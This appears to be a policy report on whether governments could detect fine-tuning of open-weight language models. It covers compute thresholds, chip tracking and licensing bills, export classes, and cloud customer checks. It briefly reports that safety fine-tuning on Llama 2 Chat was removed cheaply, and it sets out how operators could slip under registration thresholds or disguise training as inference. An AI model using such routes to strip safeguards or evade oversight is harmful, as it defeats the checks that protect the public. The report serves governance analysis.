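Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a company could have exploited this gap before the order was revoked. The company could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then added a large amount of general-purpose training and called it fine-tuning.

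California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, for fine-tuning a covered model. That is about 7 million times the number of operations in the example run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. For a 70B model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, 15% would be 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 225,000 times the compute of the example run.

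A rule of this kind works better for general ability than for narrow skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models that fine-tuning changed considerably, especially on narrow tasks, with less than 10% of the original training compute. One was Minerva, which Google fine-tuned for mathematics.

### The draft treaty's limits on fine-tuning

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could examine the training code and data. The treaty defines training as including any search or learning method that changes a model's weights, so it would also cover MeZO, which trains using forward passes alone.

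The separate limit for fine-tuning is a response to open-weight models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and that the weights of many such models would be public by the time a treaty took effect. They conclude that a treaty could not stop people from using these models but could prevent large modifications to them.

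To enforce the limits, the treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a registered and monitored facility. A cluster can exceed that threshold in either speed or accelerator memory (the memory attached to its AI chips). The memory threshold is 1,280 GB, so it would take 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each to exceed it. Exceeding the speed threshold would take more than 16 cards, since each is slower than an H100.

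Main memory does not count towards either limit. The server that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 had over a terabyte of main memory but used only about 70 GB of GPU memory, far too little to require registration.

Some runs large enough to require reporting could also be done on hardware too small to require registration. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register, although at full speed it could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^23 in about ten weeks. A server with eight gaming cards, each running at 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would pass 10^22 operations in just over three months. The owners would have to report these runs, but inspectors would not observe the machines directly. Scher and colleagues try to narrow this gap by asking governments to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips.

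The treaty is meant to exempt the example run. Scher and colleagues leave every run below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, and they chose that threshold partly to keep hobbyists from crossing it by accident.

### Are thresholds measuring the wrong thing?

Thresholds are meant to pick out the few developers at the frontier, so their supporters would not see the example run as a failure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but point out that nobody can reliably predict this before training, whereas developers can estimate compute. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities, but values it because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. A compute threshold also keeps the list of models short, with around 20 appearing to exceed 10^25 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote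 their paper.

A threshold of 4 × 10^18 FLOP would be low enough to include the example run, but it would also apply to anyone who trained a model on a gaming card for a full day, including many students. The regulator would receive far too many reports to read.

Compute thresholds are harder to defend as a measure of risk once a model's weights are public. Lermen and colleagues needed less than $200 to remove Llama 2 Chat's refusals. At $2 per GPU-hour, $200 would buy 100 hours. An H100 running at its full rated speed for that long would perform about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, which is less than 1/250 of the draft treaty's limit for fine-tuning and would barely change the total compute recorded for the model.

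The debate over SB 1047 raised the same issue more broadly. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. They also cite the researcher Sara Hooker, who objects that thresholds don't capture the many techniques that greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute.

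Testing what models can do would address part of this criticism, because a regulator could test a published model however little compute its modification took. If a modified model stays on its owner's computer, the regulator must first find out that it exists, which is also a problem for compute thresholds.

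## What could chips report about their own use, and are consumer cards covered?

Some data-centre chips can already provide signed evidence of roughly where they are, but no chip on general sale keeps a trustworthy record of which models it has trained. Neither Nvidia's tracking software nor the main US bill on chip tracking covers gaming cards.

Tracking has five steps: establishing that a card exists, where it is, that it is training, which model it is training, and for what purpose. The table lists the main mechanisms by how far each would get through these steps, and none reaches the last one.

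| Mechanism | Furthest step | Does it exist? | Could it tell fine-tuning from a game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sales and owners | 1 | Proposed for data-centre chips | No |
| Location verification | 2 | Yes, on Nvidia data-centre chips | No |
| Time-limited operating licence | 2 | Proposed | No |
| Usage counter | Part of 3 | Yes, on most cards, but under the owner's control | Often, but it could mistake running a model for training one |
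| Signed snapshots of weights | 4 | Research design | Yes |

### Registers of sales and owners

Sastry and colleagues discuss a register of chip transfers that would cover only data-centre AI chips, and no such international register exists yet. Gaming cards appear only in the ordinary records of shops and manufacturers, which are scattered across many companies and usually end at the first resale.

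Even a complete register would not show what buyers did with their cards, and it would be very large. Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had one of its RTX graphics chips, although only a small share of those chips have 24 GB of memory.

### Location checks

IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours checking a chip's location by signal delay instead of satellite positioning, since GPS signals are easy to fake. A check takes three steps:

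1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

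Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 km away, which rules out mainland China, more than 1,500 km from Singapore. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. It works only if the secret key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copied the key could answer from a different machine.

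*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have built this and demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet already uses something similar to locate its own AI chips across its data centres.

#### What Nvidia can locate

Nvidia introduced a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia said that the service is optional and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The location feature relies on network data and system settings instead of a positioning chip. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* says Nvidia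 designed it for companies managing many chips, not for tracking consumers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the service would become compulsory for some customers, but gave no starting date. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use it to show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Nvidia said the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

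How much of this evidence is hard to forge depends on the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists three supported generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and reports that only the last two provide cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) makes a broader claim, that every Nvidia data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate that signs the data the GPU sends, including network delay. The RTX 5090 gaming card also belongs to the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for data centres and lists only data-centre GPUs as covered.

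The method's accuracy suits export control much better than it would suit a search for home users. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, as putting that accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle with a 20-mile radius has about twice the area of Greater London. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a circle that size would contain a very large number of gaming PCs. Home internet connections would make the method less accurate, because a connection that adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip increases the circle's radius by 1,000 km.

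#### The industry's objections

Nvidia and its trade association have questioned whether chip tracking works, is safe or is needed. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia has also said that the diversion authorities have found is insignificant. Its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that a built-in means of disabling chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

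The claim that tracking might not work now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Action Fund also points out that the trade associations' position is circular, since they say the technology needs validation at global scale before any law requires it. Nvidia's new rule for overseas cloud companies may provide some of that validation.

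The security objection, which is harder to dismiss, applies mostly to controls that can switch a chip off. A location check does not need that ability.

### Operating licences

A location check alone does not work if the owner disconnects the machine. An operating licence would give the owner a reason to keep it connected, because the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, describes a mechanism called offline licensing. The chip's maker or a regulator issues a signed licence for a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature, counts down the remaining use as it works, and needs a new licence when the old one runs out. It does not need a constant internet connection, since the owner can carry the new licence to the machine.

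The same paper proposes another control, called a fixed set, which would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips. This would make it hard for a buyer to combine many permitted chips into a cluster for training large models. It would not hinder the example run, which needs only two cards.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

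Even if such a rule were extended to gaming cards, it would not reveal what a card was doing. The example run takes about a day, so a month-long licence would allow about thirty such runs. A licence that limited the number of operations would also be a problem, because games use many operations too.

### Usage counters

Gaming cards already have counters, and ordinary driver software shows the owner how busy the card is, how much memory it is using and how much power it draws. Fleet Intelligence collects similar figures from data-centre chips, including utilisation and memory bandwidth. Gaming cards lack a way to send their figures to somebody else in a form that the owner cannot change.

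A total count of operations, even if accurate, would not help much to distinguish fine-tuning from gaming. The example run takes 4.2 × 10^18 operations. An RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second, so a game that kept it at a third of that rate would reach the same total in a little over 40 hours, which many people play in a month.

Counting by type of operation works better. Recent gaming cards have separate circuits for multiplying matrices, and these circuits do most of the computation in fine-tuning. Games also use them, for example to sharpen a low-resolution image, but in short bursts for each frame. A card that used them continuously for 23 hours without rendering an image would probably not be running a game.

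It could easily be running a language model, though. Running a model takes about 2ND operations, a third of the 6ND in the example run. The example run therefore uses as many operations as a 70B model processing 30 million tokens, which an owner could reach by using the model to process a large collection of documents. Memory use does little to distinguish fine-tuning from running a model, because the compressed weights fill most of the two cards' memory in both cases.

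The timing of a chip's work might distinguish fine-tuning from inference, but not if the owner trains with MeZO, which uses only forward passes, as inference does. Network traffic helps cloud companies identify training, but it would add little here because a single home computer produces almost none while training.

### Signed records of training

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes a design that would let governments check that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. Developers would not have to hand over their models and data.

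In this design, the chip's own protected software occasionally saves a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a fuller record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector later takes some of the chips, reads the fingerprints and asks the developer to account for them. The inspector can check the developer's record by repeating a small part of the training and seeing whether it leads from one set of weights to the next. The design also includes monitoring chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips that inspectors don't know about.

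This would reach step 4, because fingerprints that match a known run identify the model. A game has no model weights to match. But Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices, and the method depends on scale, which makes it unsuitable for them.

If a forbidden run used 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips, inspectors would need to examine a random sample of about 230 chips to have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used only two chips, they would need to examine about 68,000 for the same chance. For gaming cards, they would also have to visit people's homes.

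The methods that make home fine-tuning possible would also complicate the records. Training an adapter changes only about 0.4 GB of numbers, while 36 GB of weights stay frozen. A fingerprint of the whole memory would register the change, but one that sampled a small part to save computation would usually miss it. With offloading, a card holds only a layer or two at a time, so a snapshot would capture a fragment of the model.

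Later work has moved towards checking compliance on the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing designed to reveal tampering. The processor would confirm that a workload follows agreed rules without revealing its other details to an inspector. This is also a design for future data-centre hardware, and a software update could not add it to a card in an existing PC.

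### The cryptocurrency limiter of 2021

Nvidia has tried once to make gaming cards treat one kind of work differently. In early 2021, so many people were buying the cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum that gamers could not find any. Nvidia announced that a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company wanted to keep gaming cards for gamers and steer miners towards a separate product line.

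The first version of the limiter worked for about three weeks after the card went on sale in February 2021. Nvidia extended a revised limiter to several other cards in May 2021. Miners recovered much of the lost speed within months, and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining a few months later, which removed the reason for the limiter.

Nvidia had considerable advantages in this case because it controlled the chip, the built-in software and the driver, and was looking for a single, well-documented calculation that nobody runs by accident. Fine-tuning has no such distinctive calculation, because it consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications used to run a finished model. Many people would have reasons to defeat a limiter on fine-tuning, including researchers and small companies whose legitimate work it slowed.

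The limiter still hindered miners for more than a year, so such controls can have some effect. A delay of that length may be useful to a company trying to sell cards to gamers, but it would be less useful to a government concerned about safeguards, because one person who gets past the control can publish a modified model for everyone else.

### Are top gaming cards in the controlled classes?

US export rules sort products into numbered classes. Class 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and other equipment that contain them. Numbers ending in .z, such as 3A001.z, 4A003.z and 5A002.z, cover products that belong to another class, for instance because they contain encryption, but also reach the performance thresholds for AI chips.

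The main limit uses a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Under the October 2023 rules, a chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the class whatever its purpose. An RTX 4090 can perform about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 660 × 8 = 5,280 and is in the class. A chip that scores less than 4,800 is outside the class if its maker did not design or market it for data centres, even if a data-centre chip with the same score would be inside.

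| Card | GPU memory | Approximate score | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 24 GB | 2,300 | No |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 24 GB | 5,300 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D, a version for China (2023) | 24 GB | 4,700 | No |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB | 6,700 | Yes |

The best gaming cards of the last two generations are therefore in the controlled classes, though the rules treat them more leniently than data-centre chips with similar scores. For example, an exporter could send an RTX 4090 to China after notifying the government, but would need a licence to send a similar data-centre chip.

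The score measures speed and does not account for memory. An RTX 3090 has as much memory as an RTX 4090 and would only be slower on the example run, but it is outside the class.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks or something equivalent for exported AI chips. Two later texts show how its treatment of gaming cards has changed. The first is a marked-up draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The second is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill.

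| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Classes covered | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z and similar | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z classes and similar |
| Gaming cards | The Commerce Secretary may take out products not marketed for AI data centres | The definition leaves out products not designed or marketed for data centres |
| Duty at export | Chips must have location verification | Chips must have a mechanism that shows whether they have gone to a country of concern |
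| Diversion | Licence holders must report credible information about it | The final rule may require a report when a check fails |
| Study of workload checks | Listed, apparently in wording marked for deletion | Absent |
| Chips inside the US | The duty arises only at export or on transfer abroad | Exempt in so many words |

The definition in the July 2025 draft followed the export classes, so it covered the RTX 4090 and 5090. Under another clause, however, nothing in the Act directed the Secretary to require security mechanisms for products not marketed for AI data centres. The Secretary would not have had to include gaming cards, but the draft did not clearly forbid it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the draft bill as explicitly excluding consumer hardware, which is somewhat stronger than this wording.

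The June 2026 text excludes gaming cards from the definition and requires the Secretary to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres.

Whether a card is covered therefore depends on how it is marketed. The RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card, use the same Nvidia chip design, but only the L40S would need a security mechanism when exported. The exemption for chips in the United States is broader because it applies to every product. The Act would not cover someone there who fine-tuned a model at home, whether on a second-hand H100 or a gaming card.

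The Act stops at step 2 even for the chips it covers. The Secretary could keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, and require companies to supply this information. An exporter could comply through inspections, sworn statements by a trusted company or signal-delay checks. Infobae reports that in September 2026 CSET judged signal-delay checks the cheapest of these. According to the June text, the Act does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, so it would not introduce the kind of operating licences Foster wants.

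The study of workload checks would have been the Act's closest step toward finding out what a chip is doing. The July 2025 draft shows old and new wording together, and "workload verification methods" appears in a list that its editors seem to have been deleting. The assessments in the June 2026 text cover smuggling and tampering, with only a general allowance for other methods that prevent unauthorised use.

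#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Their effort gained momentum in November from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

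Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package. If it becomes law on the June timetable, the Commerce Department will have a year to write the final rule, so the duty would probably begin around the end of 2027.

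The same package includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts who may buy chips but doesn't track them. It would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern, for at least 18 months by Eastland's account. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban. The Act applies to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so it automatically excludes gaming cards, whereas the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act left it to the Secretary to decide whether to cover them.

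### Cards already in people's homes

A future law could in principle require new gaming cards to report on their own use, but it would have little effect on the cards people already own.

A regulator can trust a chip's reports only if the chip has a secret key that the owner cannot read or copy, and protected software that uses it. Nvidia provides this for recent data-centre chips but has not offered an equivalent for consumer cards such as the RTX 3090 or 4090. A software update might make those cards send reports, but without suitable hardware protection, the owner could alter the reports or send them from another machine.

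Owners would also have to install the update. A card that works today will keep working with its current driver, and a computer can fine-tune a model offline once the weights and data are on its disk. Nvidia could withhold new drivers from people who refused, which might persuade gamers who want to play the latest releases, but someone who keeps an old PC for training models would lose much less.

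Rules on new products usually rely on old ones wearing out or becoming obsolete. For fine-tuning this could take a long time, since an older card with enough memory still works, only more slowly. The RTX 3090 in Yuan and colleagues' 2026 tests was already a six-year-old model.

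## What do cloud customer checks show, and what falls outside them?

A cloud company knows much more about a chip it rents out than anyone knows about one in a private home. It knows the customer's name and payment details, which chips they used, and for how long. In recent tests, researchers could also tell training from other work by a chip's power draw about 97% of the time. But governments and researchers designed most customer checks for people who rent hundreds or thousands of chips. None of the rules and proposals below would make a cloud company report the rental of one chip for a day.

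The example run needs less than a day. It fits in the memory of one H100, which would finish it in about three hours at 40% of its rated speed. At $2 per hour, that would cost about $6.

### What a cloud company can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues compare cloud companies to banks and airlines, which governments already require to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. They suggest four roles for cloud companies: protecting AI models from theft, recording how much computing each customer uses, verifying what customers say about their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

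Much of this needs no access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues assess what a company could establish from the information it already has:

- **Who the customer is.** This is probably feasible if the process is rigorous and concentrates on large customers.
- **How much computing a job used.** This is feasible for large training runs and for large services that run finished models.
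- **Whether the job is training.** This is probably feasible, again for large jobs.
- **What the model is learning from.** A company cannot currently check this without seeing the customer's code or data.

The second item follows from the bill. Cloud companies charge by the hour, so they can calculate an upper limit:

operations ≤ number of chips × seconds rented × top speed of one chip

An H100 can perform at most about 10^19 operations in three hours. The example run uses 4.2 × 10^18, so an estimate based on the billed hours is about 2.5 times the true figure. That error would matter for a customer near a legal threshold, but this customer is far below one.

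Some companies also sell "confidential computing", which uses encryption and protected hardware to hide a customer's data even from the company that owns the machine. Heim and colleagues hope customers could one day use it to prove facts about their training without revealing anything else. For now, it mostly reduces what the company can see.

Renting out computing power also gives a government more control than selling chips does. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody can recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time.

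### The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed

Egan and Heim based their scheme on banking's know-your-customer rules, which help to detect money laundering. A cloud company would collect a business customer's registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or otherwise controls it. The company would check these against official registers and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would then keep watching for use that did not match the answer, such as signs of training from a customer who had said it would only run finished models. The company would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

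These checks would start only near the scale of GPT-4, which Egan and Heim say cost an estimated $50 million to train. They expected only a handful of models to qualify at first. The high threshold would limit compliance costs, which they had reason to worry about, since financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

The scheme's proponents acknowledged that it would miss some less advanced models that needed little computing but already raised concerns about chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They left those risks to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to include every model would produce too much information to be useful.

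Egan and Heim's main worry about evasion was "structuring". US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could similarly divide a large training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, although competition law may make that difficult. Someone fine-tuning a 70B model wouldn't need to split the work, because it uses too little compute to be reported in the first place.

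### What the rules require

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the identity checks in Executive Order 14110. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to cover American customers at frontier scale too. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

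This proposal came closest to covering fine-tuning jobs small enough to run on home hardware. If a foreigner had rented one graphics card for an afternoon, the cloud company would have had a verified name on file, which investigators could have used later if the resulting model caused harm. The proposal would not have created such a record for an American, and neither customer would have appeared in a report to the government.

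#### Renting as an export

Recent American rules aim more narrowly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls, and until recently it did not count cloud services as exports. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to let the bureau treat them as exports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bureau could then extend existing controls to remote use that might seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

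The bill lets the bureau make rules, and those rules would determine what size of rental matters. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the Senate has not passed the bill. It lapses unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

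The bureau went ahead without waiting, and its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will rent out a large amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that export rules use to rate chips. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

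The threshold measures the speed of the hardware, regardless of how long a customer uses it. It also appears to apply to the total capacity that a data centre provides to all such companies, so one card rented to a small Chinese firm could count towards the total but would not prompt a report of its own.

The rule extends customer checks to data centres outside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the bureau expects chip exporters to obtain records of a data centre's checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A cautious data centre might therefore ask all its customers about ownership, even those who rent very little, but an individual in Berlin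 or Ohio could answer the question and continue renting.

It is uncertain how well the rule will stand up in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the bureau that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations. It also notes that the bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new powers.

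#### Rules in Europe and Malaysia

The EU's AI Act requires whoever trains or modifies a model to count the operations used. *在Amazon SageMaker AI上导航EU AI Act对LLM微调的要求*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a free tool that counts the operations in a fine-tuning run and compares them with the Act's thresholds. Customers choose whether to switch it on, and the record goes into their own storage. The tool helps honest developers show that they complied, but it does not alert a regulator.

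Two other rules apply to data centres themselves, but neither would identify a customer. Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Whose use it covers | Size | Would it report one card rented for a day? |
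|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal from 2023 | Customers near the frontier | About the scale of GPT-4 | No |
| Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Any size for identity checks, large models for reports | No, but a foreigner's identity would be on file |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Not by itself |
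| US rule of November 2026 | In force | Companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries | About 750 H100s | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers, who do their own counting | One third of the original training compute, or a fallback | No |

### Can a cloud company tell that a customer is training?

A cloud company cannot tell from bills alone whether a customer trained a model, ran one or simulated the weather. To classify workloads, it has to use other signals, most of which are strong when thousands of chips train together but weak when a single card trains an adapter.

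| Signal | Large training run | Adapter run on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Thousands of chips speed up and slow down together at every step | One chip's ups and downs |
| Network traffic | Chips exchange gradients constantly | Almost none after the model and data arrive |
| Memory use | Gradients and optimizer state take up most of the space | Mostly frozen weights, as when running a model |
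| Duration | Weeks or months without a break | Hours |

In the past year, researchers have had good results detecting training on single chips. The simplest method uses the counters that Nvidia's standard software already reports. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a classifier took readings such as temperature, clock speed, power and memory use once a second and identified training with 98.2% accuracy across different hardware. That result assumes an honest operator, because the readings come from software that the operator controls and nothing currently proves that they are genuine or newly recorded.

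An outside measurement is harder to fake. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current flowing to one H200 GPU, taken ten million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier labelled each recording as training, a model in use or something else, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1 when averaged over the three classes with equal weight.

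The researchers then acted as a dishonest operator and altered the training program in four ways to make it look like a model in use, which gave them another 680 recordings. For three of the four methods, a strengthened classifier still caught at least 99% of the training, even though it had no earlier examples of the method being tested. This is encouraging for data centre inspections, but the results come from one chip in a laboratory. A follow-up, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), examines a case closer to a real inspection, in which an operator declares that a chip is serving users and hides short episodes of training among that work.

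#### Why adapters are harder to recognise

The weight update was a particularly clear sign of training in the power measurements. Training an adapter makes the update very short because it has so few weights to update. In the example run on a data-centre card, the update would take one or two milliseconds of a training step that lasts about a second. A counter that takes one reading per second would almost always miss it. A probe that takes ten million readings per second would take thousands during each update, but the classifier would still have to learn to recognise such a brief update.

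Other signs remain, since the program still alternates between forward and backward passes. Somebody could probably build a good classifier for adapter runs on single cards. The published accuracy figures are not evidence that one exists, because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of jobs in the test.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a cloud company rents out 10,000 single cards, 500 of them are training, and its classifier is right 98.2% of the time for both groups. The classifier would correctly flag 491 cards, but it would also flag 171 that were not training. Almost all of the 491 would belong to students, researchers and businesses with lawful projects. The company would know that these customers were training a model, but not which model or why.

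Classifying individual machines could be more useful for finding large training runs split among cloud companies than for finding a lone fine-tuning run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that the companies could uncover such a split run if each could first recognise training on its own machines. They would then look for many matching pieces, which a lone fine-tuning run does not have.

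### Managed services, rented cards and owned machines

How much an outsider can learn about a fine-tuning run depends mostly on who operates the software.

| Where the run takes place | Customer's identity | Hours and hardware | Base model | Training data and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Account and payment details | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company looks |
| Card rented from a cloud company | Account and payment details | Yes | Only by inspecting the customer's files | Only by inspecting the customer's files |
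| Gaming card rented through a marketplace | Account and payment details | Yes | The card's owner may be able to look | The card's owner may be able to look |
| Owned machine | No | No | No | No |

#### Managed services

With a managed service, the customer supplies examples or a way to score answers, and the company runs the training on its own chips. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes such a service for Kimi K3, which is too large for any home machine. The customer's program sends instructions over the internet to process a batch, update the adapter or generate an answer, and Fireworks carries them out on a shared pool of GPUs.

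The service is cheap. Fireworks estimates that a small reinforcement-learning run, with about 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens, costs around $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, 10 million tokens would cost about $750. Fireworks currently offers the service as a private preview to customers who request access, and each can run up to eight training jobs at once.

Fireworks necessarily knows which model the customer is training. The training text passes through its machines, which also store and run the adapter. Fireworks could therefore search the text for harmful material, or test whether the finished model still refuses dangerous requests. Of the arrangements compared here, this is the only one in which the company reaches the fourth and fifth steps of tracking, the model and its purpose, through its ordinary work.

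In reinforcement learning, the customer's own program scores the answers, so Fireworks could see which answers earned a reward but not the rule behind the scores. It would also have to decide to look, and the announcement doesn't mention identity checks or any review of what customers train on. No rule in the table above would require either for a $65 job.

#### Rented cards

Somebody who rents a bare GPU gets an empty machine and installs all the software on it. The cloud company has records of the account, the payment and the hours of use, and it can also collect power and network readings. It could inspect the files on an unencrypted machine, but customers pay partly for the assurance that it will not, and Egan and Heim expected strong industry resistance to any rule requiring such inspections.

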